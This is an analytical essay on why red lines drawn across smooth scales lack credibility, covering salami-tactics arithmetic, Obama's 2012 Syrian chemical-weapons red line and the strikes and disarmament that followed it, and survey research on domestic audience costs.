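# The credibility of red lines drawn across continuous quantities

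## What a red line is and why a smooth scale makes it hard to defend

A red line is a stated limit with a threat, explicit or implied, to punish whoever crosses it. Governments draw red lines around rivals' weapons programmes, troop movements and treatment of civilians, and the threatened punishment ranges from sanctions to war. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, describes a red line as a kind of tripwire: the defending state names a prohibited act and tells the other side, publicly or through back channels, that it will retaliate. The phrase took on this meaning in the 1970s and has since largely replaced the older "line in the sand".

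The purpose of a red line is deterrence, which means persuading someone not to act by making the likely consequences worse than the likely gain. When deterrence works, nobody has to carry out the threat. It works only if the target believes the threat, and the credibility of a red line is how likely the target thinks the defender is to carry out the threat after a crossing. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, thought that the hardest part of deterrence was communicating one's intentions. States sometimes bluff. They also make threats sincerely and then change their minds when the moment comes, since "many territories are just not worth a war". So the target has to judge whether the defender will still think punishment is worthwhile once the line has been crossed.

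In AI policy, a "red line" often means only the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) treats red lines as thresholds of unacceptable risk from particular AI uses, behaviours or capabilities, and relies on a separate system of incident monitoring for the evidence needed to enforce them. Such a threshold deters nobody until someone attaches a believable punishment to it.

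Some acts make natural limits because they either happen or don't, such as troops crossing a border. A continuous quantity can grow by arbitrarily small steps, with no natural break at the limit. Examples include missile range, the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and the enrichment level of uranium, which is the percentage of it that consists of the isotope uranium-235. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, called 60 percent "a hair's breadth" away from that. No new physical effect appears between 59 and 60 percent. Such scales lack a salient limit, meaning one that stands out to both sides without anyone having to argue for it, like a border or zero.

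A red line also implies permission for whatever lies below it. If a government promises punishment at 50 on some scale, it has more or less announced that 49 is safe, and a rival that might have stopped at 20 out of caution now has reason to go further. The rival may conclude, as Guzansky warns, that the defender has no commitment to anything the line leaves out. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, points out that arms agreements contain "green lights" for specified activities alongside the prohibitions. A unilateral red line gives similar permission implicitly, by prohibiting only what lies beyond it. International law on armed force has the same problem more broadly. Its red lines are fairly clear, and Maass (2025) describes how "gray zone" aggressors stay below them, using hostile measures short of armed attack to impose losses on their victims.

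One remedy is to leave the line a little vague, so that nobody knows exactly how much is safe. Guzansky sees some merit in this, because precise limits known to both sides encourage the rival to manoeuvre around them. But a very vague line is not credible either, and the rival might cross it by accident.

### Four weaknesses

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a defender who sets red lines and a challenger who looks for ways to gain ground without crossing them. A line can leave grey areas for the challenger to use if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

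A state that wants to stop its neighbour from building up forces in a border town could threaten sanctions if the garrison passes 1,000 soldiers. That limit is arbitrary, because the 1,001st soldier is no more dangerous than the 1,000th. The state could instead threaten sanctions if the neighbour "masses troops" in the town. That is imprecise, because the two governments could argue for months about what counts as massing. A threat to punish any plan to attack from the town would be unverifiable, because outsiders have no access to the neighbour's staff meetings. A limit on soldiers is also incomplete if the neighbour can send 3,000 armed police instead.

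These weaknesses are matters of degree, and fixing one often leaves the others in place. The limit of 1,000 soldiers is exact, and an observer with binoculars might be able to check it, but it is still arbitrary. Red lines on continuous quantities usually have this problem. Drafters can make the number more precise, measure it with better instruments and close the loopholes around it without explaining why the defender would go to war over the last small increment.

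The challenger's usual move is the fait accompli. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains it with an armed robber and a man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't attack to get it back. Such bets often succeed. By Altman's count, states have seized islands from one another 36 times since 1918, and only one seizure, that of the Falklands, led to war.

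Altman's thesis supports the theory with studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, plus data on every land grab since 1918. It finds that two-thirds of the grabs targeted a grey area. That figure is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the world's contested land was grey to begin with. It also concerns awkwardly placed islands and ambiguous borders, so it is evidence about unclear lines on a map more than about smooth scales. The better argument about smooth scales is arithmetical.

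### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose a rival advances along a scale, and the total harm to the defender rises evenly with the advance, from 0 at the start to 100 units at the end. Each step adds 5 units, so the full advance takes twenty steps. Each time the rival begins a step, the defender can let it pass or enforce. Enforcement blocks the step and ends the advance for good, but it does the defender 30 units of harm.

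Suppose a defender weighs only the next step. It has announced a red line at 50, and the rival starts to move from 50 to 55. The defender would lose 30 by enforcing the line and save only 5, so it protests and does nothing else. The same is true at all twenty steps, so the defender never enforces the line and ends up losing 100 to avoid losing 30. Each decision was reasonable for a defender weighing only the next step. Smaller steps make the defender's position worse. If the rival moves by 1 at a time, the defender would lose 30 by enforcing the line and save only 1.

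Scholars of international relations call this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a game-theoretic model of the practice, quotes Schelling's description of an intruder who begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then increases the intrusion bit by bit. The victim's decision rule in the model has the same form as the sum above. The victim accepts the loss whenever the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence that retaliation could be expected to save.

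The article's main historical case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President Madison's agents encouraged a rebellion at Baton Rouge, and Madison annexed the district in 1810. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized nearly every remaining Spanish fort, supposedly exceeding his orders, and the next year Spain ceded the whole territory. Spain never went to war. But Florida is an imperfect illustration, because Spain's empire was falling apart and its leaders feared that a war would finish it. Even the whole of Florida may not have been worth fighting for. In the model's terms, enforcement probably cost more than 100 from the start, and seizing Florida all at once might have worked about as well as taking it in pieces.

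### A defender who looks ahead

A less short-sighted defender asks what happens if it never acts. With the rival at position *x*, the harm still to come is 100 − *x*, so enforcement pays as long as

100 − *x* > 30, which means *x* < 70.

The defender would give up 30 to prevent a loss of 50 at position 50, but a loss of only 10 at position 90. If positions move in steps of 5, enforcement last leaves the defender clearly better off at 65, and at 70 the defender breaks even. The last believable limit is therefore near 70, and announcing a line somewhere else does not move it. A rival can work out from these figures that a red line at 90 is a bluff.

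A line announced lower down, at 40, does not hold, even though enforcing it would prevent a loss of 60 at a loss of only 30. The defender can wait instead. Both sides can work out that the threat becomes believable at 65, and a believable threat stops the rival there without being carried out. If the defender lets the rival past 40, it loses at most the 25 units between 40 and 65, which is less than the 30 it would lose by enforcing, so it gives way and the rival advances to 65.

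The same reasoning creates another stopping point further back, at 30. Letting the rival pass 30 means losing the 35 units up to 65, so enforcement is again the better choice. Two sides that calculated perfectly would stop at 30, but only if both knew exactly what each stood to lose and trusted each other's reasoning about a later stop that neither has seen tested. I would not rely on this result for real governments. The limit near 70 is safer to use because it depends only on what the defender loses by acting and the harm that remains.

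The calculation assumes that one act of enforcement ends the advance. If it only prevented the next 20 units of harm before the rival resumed, it would not be worth 30 at any point on the scale. *Salami Tactics* describes rivals who go ahead even though they expect punishment, because they doubt that anyone can reverse the gain. Its example is Russia, which took Crimea in 2014 even though it could be nearly certain of sanctions.

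Assuming a fixed loss of 30 from enforcement also favors the defender, because rivals tend to get harder to punish as they advance. If that loss instead starts at 30 and rises by half a unit for every unit the rival gains, the limit drops from 70 to about 47.

The model also assumes that the defender detects every step and that both sides agree on how much harm each one does. Lebovic's account of the Cold War gives good reason to doubt the second assumption, because it shows that two analysts can see very different amounts of danger in the same number. American hawks and doves argued over missile counts and treaty loopholes, but their real disagreement was about what the Soviet Union wanted. The old metrics stopped mattering after Moscow accepted intrusive inspections and cuts, even though the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had changed little.

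Finally, the defender has to believe that the rival will keep going. If it puts probability *q* on an advance to 100, and otherwise expects the rival to stop after this step, enforcing a line at 50 averts 50*q* + 5(1 − *q*) on average. That exceeds 30 only if *q* is above roughly 0.56. For a line at 60, *q* must be above about 0.71. A rival therefore has good reason to present each step as the last. *Salami Tactics* lists low fear of future predation among the five conditions that favour the tactic, along with highly damaging retaliation, gains that are hard to reverse, faits accomplis that take little effort and the prospect of more to take. In the Florida case, the Americans offered Spain a firm boundary further west, and the Spanish negotiator wanted one that was "natural and clearly defined", but six years after the treaty the United States was asking Mexico to move it.

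### What the line itself is worth

So far the defender has cared only about the harm on the scale. It may also care about the line. Failing to enforce could teach the rival that later limits are soft, or teach other states that the defender's threats are empty. Call the value of avoiding all this *V*. Enforcement now pays when

harm averted + *V* > 30.

For a defender who weighs only the next step, enforcement averts 5 units of harm, so *V* must exceed 25, five times that harm. With steps of 1, *V* must exceed 29. As the steps shrink towards zero, the *V* required approaches the full cost of enforcement. If the scale had a jump, so that the step past 50 did 40 units of harm at once, enforcement would be worthwhile even if *V* were zero.

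The required value depends on where the line is and on what the defender expects to happen next:

| Line at | *V* needed, counting only the next step | *V* needed if the rival would go on to 100 | *V* needed if the rival would stop at 65 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | more than 25 | none | more than 5 |
| 50 | more than 25 | none | more than 15 |
| 60 | more than 25 | none | more than 25 |
| 80 | more than 25 | more than 10 | does not apply |
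| 90 | more than 25 | more than 20 | does not apply |

A defender who looks ahead has already counted the later steps in this contest as harm averted, and cannot count them again under *V*. For that defender, *V* has to come from elsewhere, such as other disputes or political trouble at home. A government can try to raise *V* by publicly staking its reputation on the line or passing a law that makes retreat embarrassing. Whether backing down actually does a state that much harm is a contested empirical question.

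### When each concession strengthens the rival

In the arithmetic above, the rival's gains hurt the defender but don't change who would win a fight. In practice, such gains often do affect who would win. The political scientist James Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this second case with two states dividing a territory. In each period State 1 takes what it wants, and State 2 either accepts the new division or goes to war. War eliminates one of them, and each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the period before.

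In this model, State 2 gives way slice by slice even though neither state is short-sighted or misinformed. Conceding a small slice gives State 2 a period of peace and keeps open the option of fighting next time at slightly worse odds. If the slice is small enough, State 2 prefers this to fighting today. State 1 takes exactly as much as State 2 will tolerate.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory and each slice has size

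*c*(1 − *δ*)².

Here *c* is the harm war does to State 2, measured in periods of enjoying the whole territory, and *δ* is the weight State 2 gives to the next period relative to this one. With *c* = 1, State 2 loses 1 percent of the territory per period if *δ* = 0.9 and 0.25 percent if *δ* = 0.95. Greater patience slows the loss, but State 2 still loses everything in the end. In the earlier model, a limit near 70 was believable because State 2 could be certain of stopping the advance at a loss of 30 units. Here war might not stop it, and previous concessions have already reduced State 2's chance of success.

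The slicing can stop only if extra territory does not add too much military strength. It stops at a division where State 2 is indifferent between fighting and living with that division forever. If each percentage point of territory shifts the odds by only 0.6 of a point, with *c* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9 as before, the concessions end with State 1 holding 75 percent. By then State 2's holdings have shrunk faster than its chances in a war, so fighting has become relatively more attractive. If territory shifts the odds by more than one for one, the larger state generally takes all, or nearly all, of the smaller one's territory. The model contains no announced line, and the stopping point, if there is one, depends on how much power the disputed thing confers.

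These results depend heavily on smoothness. If territory comes only in lumps, a sufficiently patient State 2 may prefer war to giving up even the smallest lump. That preference can either preserve the status quo or start the war. A river or mountain range has a similar effect if holding the far side brings a sudden military advantage. Peace in Fearon's model depends on the steps being divisible, and the defender keeps that peace by giving up territory. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism lies behind preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

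### Can any point hold if both sides expect it to?

An opposing view in bargaining theory holds that it matters much less whether a line is arbitrary. When both sides would rather settle than fight, there is a range of outcomes that each prefers to a breakdown. What each side stands to gain or lose doesn't determine which of these outcomes they settle on. At any point in the range, at least one side would retreat if pressed, and the other side knows it. People reach agreements anyway, so something else must settle the matter, and the best candidate is what each side expects the other to expect.

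If both sides treat 40 as the limit, a step to 45 matters for more than the 5 units of harm it does. The defender takes it as a sign that the rival accepts no limit, and the rival would take inaction as a sign that the defender will enforce none. Because both sides expect the line to hold, *q* in the earlier notation is close to 1, the stake at 40 is nearly 60, and enforcement is easily worthwhile, so the line does hold.

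The historical record gives this some support. Taking territory slice by slice in peacetime has been rare, with only a handful of cases since 1918, such as Germany in the 1930s and India and China around 1959 to 1962. If erosion were as easy as the arithmetic suggests, there should be more cases. But land has many rivers, roads and old borders where both sides can expect a line to be drawn, so its record is a poor guide to uranium enrichment or computing power.

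The harder problem is that expectations can settle again at a new line slightly past the old one. Driving on the right is also an arbitrary convention, but it lasts because no driver gains by switching to the left alone, whereas a rival does gain by crossing a red line. Suppose the rival goes to 45 and then sincerely offers to treat 45 as the limit. The new line would be as self-supporting as the old one, and the defender would lose 30 to get back 5. A limit of zero is harder to renegotiate this way because any higher limit would no longer be zero.

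So shared expectations can make an arbitrary point defensible, provided both sides believe that the first breach would lead to the loss of everything behind it. A clear announcement does not create that belief by itself. Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and prefers tripwires, with West Berlin as the precedent. Because Allied troops were in the city, even the smallest Soviet advance into it would have involved attacking them, which created a large jump in a scale that might otherwise have been smooth. It is hard to see what could serve as a similar tripwire at 60 percent enrichment.

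## The 2012 American red line on Syrian chemical weapons

The best-known red line of recent decades began as a limit on the amount of poison gas, even though it seems easier to draw the line at any use, since an army either uses gas or doesn't. In August 2012 Syria was in the second year of a civil war, and Bashar al-Assad's government held mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. At a press conference on 20 August, a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he might use American forces to secure those weapons.

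According to the White House transcript, Obama answered that the red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that "would change my calculus".

Almost every part of Obama's warning left room for argument. "A whole bunch" specifies no number. One shell presumably isn't a bunch, but ten might be. Moments later he repeated the warning without the quantity, promising "enormous consequences" for "movement on the chemical weapons front or the use of chemical weapons". Readers in Damascus could interpret the same answer as a limit on large-scale use or a ban on all use.

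The prohibited act was unclear too, because "moving around" covered movements that Washington would have viewed differently. It would have feared a transfer of shells to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Assad, but might well have welcomed a Syrian officer trucking shells away from a depot that rebels were about to overrun. The threatened response was also vague. A president's calculus can change without any visible effect in Syria. "Enormous consequences" sounded more like force, but Obama named no target and no deadline.

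### Small attacks and a rising standard of proof

Reports of gas attacks came from Homs in December 2012 and from Aleppo and Damascus the following March. On 25 April 2013 the administration told senators that its intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used sarin on a small scale. An official said on a White House briefing call that day that the agencies had physiological samples, but the chain of custody was unclear, so they couldn't confirm how the exposure had happened. The administration had therefore not yet decided whether Assad had crossed the line.

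The same official described the line more strictly than Obama had, saying it covered any use of chemical weapons and any transfer to terrorist groups. This version dropped Obama's "a whole bunch" and his loose talk of movement. But the official also wanted "airtight" information before the president acted, and cited America's history with intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, evidently meaning the false claims that preceded the invasion of Iraq.

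These two changes worked against each other. A small attack is harder to prove than a large one because it leaves fewer victims and samples, often in a place that foreign investigators can't reach. If a government bans all use but acts only on conclusive proof, the result is much like a ban on large-scale use. A ban on any gas is a simpler limit than a ban on large amounts only if the defender can detect small amounts.

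One reporter on the call relayed Senator Dianne Feinstein's warning that Assad would conclude from inaction that limited use carried no penalty, and asked whether anyone could ever meet such a standard of proof in a war zone. Another asked whether weeks or months of investigation might embolden Assad. The official replied that Washington was watching closely and had ways to establish the facts. Guzansky, writing that July, thought the administration was deliberately playing down the attacks because it lacked the political will to act.

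By June the evidence had improved. *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* reported "high confidence" that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, including sarin, several times in the past year. The agencies estimated that these attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, though Rhodes said the count was probably incomplete. The war had killed more than 90,000 people by then, so on these figures chemical weapons accounted for at most one death in 600. The number of attacks was also uncertain. The South China Morning Post's *US and Britain agree Syrian used sarin in chemical attacks* gives one allied count of 14 since 2012, and the Americans counted fewer.

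Rhodes announced that the president's calculus had changed. The visible result was more non-lethal aid for the civilian opposition and more help for the rebels' Supreme Military Council. According to Guzansky, the help for the council was to include weapons. This response fit the words "change my calculus" but not "enormous consequences". A defender that weighs only the next step would also respond this way, because each small attack added little to the harm the war was already doing.

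### Ghouta and the count of the dead

Early on 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's press conference, rockets carrying nerve agent hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. Three hospitals received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve agent exposure in less than three hours, according to the White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013). American officials had high confidence that government forces had carried out the attack. They suggested that the motive was frustration, because the army had used nearly all its conventional weapons systems and still hadn't cleared dozens of Damascus neighbourhoods of rebels.

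Estimates of the death toll differed by a factor of five. The figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. toll for Syria higher than others’* and AP's *Wide range of death tolls in alleged Syria gassing*.

| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian National Coalition (opposition) | at least 1,460 | Reports from clinics, with a list of 395 names |
| United States | 1,429, including at least 426 children | Intelligence, medical staff, witnesses, videos and social media; exact method secret |
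| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | 502 | Only victims it could identify by name |
| Doctors Without Borders | 355 | Doctors in three clinics |
| United Kingdom | at least 350 | Intelligence estimate, released before the American one |
| France | at least 281 | Deaths confirmed from videos; models allowed for up to 1,500 |

Part of the gap comes from different counting methods, since a group that counts only named victims will miss many. But American officials wouldn't explain how they had reached 1,429, and the analyst Anthony Cordesman called the figure "absurdly over-precise".

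The number mattered because the administration based its case for a strike partly on the scale of the attack. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that earlier use had led Washington to offer the rebels lethal aid, but not to contemplate direct military action. The official called Ghouta "a much larger scale of use". This reasoning brought back the "whole bunch" condition, which officials had left out when they restated the line four months earlier.

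Ghouta killed about ten times as many people in one night as all the earlier attacks combined, according to the American figures, or two to three times as many according to the lowest French figure. It was by far the largest single attack on either estimate, so nobody needed an exact count to see that Assad had crossed the line. If the massacre had been a tenth of the size, American officials could easily have ended up arguing about whether enough people had died.

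### From a planned strike to a disarmament deal

On 30 August Obama was considering a response limited to the "narrow concern around chemical weapons", with no ground troops, according to the transcript on govinfo. His coalition was already shrinking, because the House of Commons had voted 285 to 272 the day before against a motion that would have opened the way to British participation. On 31 August Obama announced that he favoured a strike but would first ask Congress for authority.

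That decision left France, which had also drawn a red line, without American support. In *Syria*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2018) describes President François Hollande as isolated and unwilling to act alone. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) leave open whether American policy was wise, but they call its execution "bungled" and blame it for needlessly harming relations with France.

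Congress looked likely to refuse to authorize a strike, which most Americans opposed. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Within hours Russia, Assad's main protector, proposed a handover, and Syria accepted. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and neither chamber ever held one. In his address to the nation on 10 September, he said that the situation had "profoundly changed" with Ghouta, according to the White House transcript. Rhodes had also announced a change in June, but evidently a smaller one.

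American and Russian negotiators agreed on terms in Geneva on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and contractors had finished destroying them by January 2016.

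Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons without a strike was an impressive result, but that is the amount Assad's officials chose to declare, and from 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that their declaration was complete. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access to sites and more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 an OPCW team found chemical munitions that the old government had never declared, including rockets of the same type as those fired at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW disclosed the find in its monthly update of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

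By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Inspectors have more sites to visit, and France's delegate told the Security Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal" the size of the hidden programme. The share of Syria's actual arsenal that the 2013 deal removed is still unknown.

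### Chlorine, sarin and the strikes of 2017 and 2018

The deal did not end the gas attacks. It left Syria with chlorine, which water plants and factories need and which the convention bans only as a weapon. Government helicopters began dropping it on rebel areas in 2014. In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks during the war. It attributed about 98 percent of them to the government and the rest to Islamic State. About 90 percent came after the Ghouta attack, and most involved chlorine.

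The United States answered two of these attacks, less than 1 percent, with missiles. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and three days later President Donald Trump ordered a strike of 59 cruise missiles on the Shayrat air base. On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, a town in Ghouta. A week later American, British and French forces hit three sites in Syria's chemical weapons programme. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2018) contrasted this attempt to hit the heart of the programme with the previous year's strike on the aircraft that delivered the gas.

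Tertrais, writing a month before Douma, gave several practical reasons why most chlorine attacks brought no such response. Some effects of chlorine on the body resemble those of ordinary explosions, so its use is harder to confirm than sarin's. Recent attacks also seemed to have been launched from the ground, which made the firing point harder to locate and left no obvious air base to bomb in return. And it wasn't clear that these attacks had killed anyone.

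Deaths mattered because France had changed its red line. In May 2017 President Emmanuel Macron promised reprisals for "any use of chemical weapons". By March 2018 his office was promising a response to proven use that killed civilians. Like Obama's officials, Macron first ruled out all use and later made his response depend on how much harm it did. Chlorine suits an attacker who wants to stay below such a limit. Tertrais thought the attacks were meant to terrify civilians into fleeing, which doesn't require many deaths.

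The death tolls of the chemical attacks fit the record of Western strikes better than a line between chlorine and sarin does. Small sarin attacks brought no strike in 2012 or 2013. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian aircraft had also dropped sarin on Ltamenah twice in late March 2017. Nobody retaliated, though Western governments may not have known about it at the time. The Douma attack involved chlorine and brought the heaviest Western strike of the war. Both Western strikes followed attacks that killed dozens of people in one place. But these are only a handful of cases under two presidents, and Ghouta, with by far the most deaths, brought no strike.

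### Did the red line fail?

Assad's forces carried out a few small chemical attacks, then more of them, then the attack on Ghouta. This order fits the interpretation that Obama's vagueness about the amount invited Assad to test him, and that each weak response encouraged a larger attack. But American officials traced Ghouta to a stalled offensive, and nothing in their assessment suggests that Assad based his decision on the phrase "a whole bunch". Four months earlier, they had also restated the line as a ban on any use, and that did not stop him.

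The vagueness probably did more harm to decision-making in Washington than to deterrence in Damascus. The administration had never settled how much gas was too much, so it had to decide again after each attack, when the drawbacks of intervening were obvious.

Bowen, Knopf and Moran (2020), in *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, put less weight on the wording. They consider the threat's credibility alongside the target's motivations and assurance, which is the target's confidence that it will escape punishment if it complies. They argue that toughness plus the threat of air strikes, which they call "resolve plus bombs", was not enough to change Syria's calculations. According to a review by Quillen (2026), *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, they argue in a later book that Assad feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air strike. If they are right, a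 sharper line would probably have failed too, unless the threatened punishment endangered Assad's hold on power. Obama was unwilling to go that far, partly because he feared that Islamic extremists would replace Assad.

Quillen, a former intelligence analyst, likes the book but finds its explanation a little too flexible. With three factors available, the book can choose whichever one suits each outcome, and it sometimes seems to infer that Assad felt threatened from the fact that he used sarin. The explanation also fits awkwardly with the end of the war in late 2024, when rebels were closing in on the capital and Assad's rule was in more danger than ever, yet he did not use gas. The book attributes this to the speed of his fall and the weakness of his army, but Quillen still wants to know why he didn't at least try.

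The more favourable reading is that the threat removed a declared arsenal without military action. Scholars usually expect it to be harder to make a government give something up than to deter it from acting, because giving something up means yielding publicly. Knopf told Middlebury that "exactly the opposite happened" in Syria.

Part of the explanation may be that Assad faced a much more definite threat in September 2013 than he had a year earlier. He had committed the violation, Obama was publicly arguing for a strike, and Washington could offer to call it off in return for the weapons. Russia supplied the assurance that had been missing. According to Quillen's account of the book, Russian backing gave Assad enough confidence that he could surrender his stocks without losing power. The 2012 red line put Obama under pressure to respond, but it is hard to give it much of the credit for the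 deal, which also needed a specific threat and Russia's help.

Tertrais believes the regime would probably have used far more sarin if Western governments had not mobilised over the issue, which is plausible but impossible to test. But he also thinks the retreat and the disarmament plan restored Assad's political legitimacy and left the opposition feeling abandoned, and he notes that some analysts believe the episode encouraged Russia in Ukraine.

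The red line failed to deter small chemical attacks and then a very large one. The disarmament deal was still worth having, even though Syria hid some of its weapons and chlorine attacks continued for years. The limited strike that Obama was considering on 30 August 2013 would probably have left Assad with most of the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared under the deal.

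## Whether public red lines bind leaders at home

Obama warned Assad in front of reporters rather than privately. Many political scientists think publicity makes a threat more believable, because voters dislike leaders who make threats and then back down. They call the resulting political damage at home an audience cost. In the arithmetic of small steps, it forms part of *V*, the value to the defender of avoiding a retreat, so a large enough audience cost would make even an arbitrary line worth enforcing.

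### How a threat could separate the resolved from the bluffers

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that lasts until one side gives up or attacks. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever is in dispute and also incurs an audience cost, which rises as the public confrontation goes on.

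Suppose a rival is about to do 20 units of harm, and fighting to stop it would do 30. A leader who sees the stakes this way would give in, but a more resolved leader might put the rival's harm at 40 and fight. The rival can't tell which kind of leader it faces. If threats carry no penalty, both kinds will make them, and the rival learns nothing from hearing one.

If backing down also carries an audience cost of 8, only the bluffer ever incurs it, because the resolved leader never backs down. A bluff then saves 20 if it works and loses 8 if the rival calls it, so it is worth trying only if its chance of working is above about 29 percent. With an audience cost of 2, a 10 percent chance would be enough. Higher audience costs deter more bluffers, which makes the remaining threats easier to believe.

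Once the audience cost passes 10, the bluffer loses more than 30 in total by retreating, so fighting becomes the better option even for a leader who never meant to fight. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, explain that a leader who is visibly committed to fighting wins the crisis. If both leaders commit themselves before either notices that the other has, they can end up at war.

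In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) counts at least five premises that must all hold for the argument to work. One, which Slantchev doubts, is that audience costs can grow large enough to make a leader prefer war to a concession. Another is that a public threat doesn't also make it harder for the opponent to give in. The best-known claim in this literature, that democracies make more credible threats, is a hypothesis Fearon added to the model rather than a result he derived from it. He considered it plausible on the assumption that democratic leaders face stronger audiences.

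Voters also have no obvious reason to punish a leader for backing out of a war they don't want. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* uses a formal model to suggest that punishment stops leaders from starting crises in bad circumstances. In the model, a voter's best policy always makes leaders less likely to stay in office after backing down than after not starting a crisis. But the policy punishes backing down more than fighting only when war would cause very large losses. When the losses would be fairly small, it punishes fighting more, so voters who followed it would discourage empty threats without binding leaders to carry them out.

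### What the survey experiments found

The first direct evidence came from Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Leaders choose when to make threats, which makes real crises hard to compare, so Tomz put hypothetical crises into public opinion surveys. He randomly assigned some respondents to read about a president who stayed out of the crisis and others to read about one who made a threat and then backed down. A gap in approval between the groups should therefore come from the empty threat.

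Respondents thought less of the president who backed down. This disapproval appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active people. It also grew with escalation, so a president who retreated after a show of force lost more approval than one who had only made a verbal threat. When asked why they disapproved, people tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

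This penalty binds a president only if it is larger than the political penalty for going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz hadn't compared the two, and ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. If backing down would lower a president's approval by 10 points and an unpopular war would lower it by 15, voters give the president a reason to back down.

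The basic comparison also combines two penalties. When a president threatens force and then retreats, he has broken a promise, but some voters also dislike the threat itself. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) separates these penalties into an inconsistency cost and a belligerence cost. Only the inconsistency cost gives a leader a reason to enforce a red line. By the time a rival crosses the line, the leader has already incurred the belligerence cost and can't reverse it by going to war. If each cost accounts for half of a 20-point drop in approval, enforcing the red line would avoid only 10 points of the drop.

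If voters simply dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, found that respondents punished both this and backing out of a threat, but punished backing out more. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for backing out. But respondents supported a leader who broke a promise to stay out as much as one who behaved consistently.

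That result also matters for a red line's implied promise to hold back if the rival stops short of it. If voters don't mind a leader breaking such a promise, the rival can't count on them to enforce it and has less reason to trust that stopping short will keep it safe.

Partisanship doesn't seem to remove audience costs, the penalty voters impose on leaders for empty threats. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, reported in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs. Researchers disagree more about why voters impose them. Tomz's preliminary evidence suggested that voters worry about the country's or the leader's international reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a 2019 Duck of Minerva piece in which a co-author describes research with Nicholas Sambanis,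 argues that voters care more about whether the leader seems competent, and that earlier work overestimated audience costs.

If the public judges leaders on competence, it should punish a leader less for backing down with a good reason. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in *When Backing Down is the Right Decision* (2012), using an experiment modelled on Tomz's. According to Snyder and Borghard, who worked from a 2009 draft, the most important factor was the president's ability to control what the public heard early in the crisis. The penalty shrank sharply when the president could point to "new information" that made retreat prudent.

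### Leaders who backed down

People may punish hypothetical presidents more than real ones for breaking a threat, because a survey draws their attention to it. Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for a public that opposed military action before the leader threatened it and then punished the leader for not carrying it out, but found no clear case.

Suez comes closest to a clean test. In October 1956, after Egypt had nationalised the canal, Britain and France gave it a 12-hour ultimatum to let their troops occupy positions there. Egypt refused. The two governments bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then gave up within days under American financial pressure. British pollsters were asking questions throughout:

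| 1956 | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Threaten to send troops unless Egypt agrees to British proposals? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Was military action right? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was it right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

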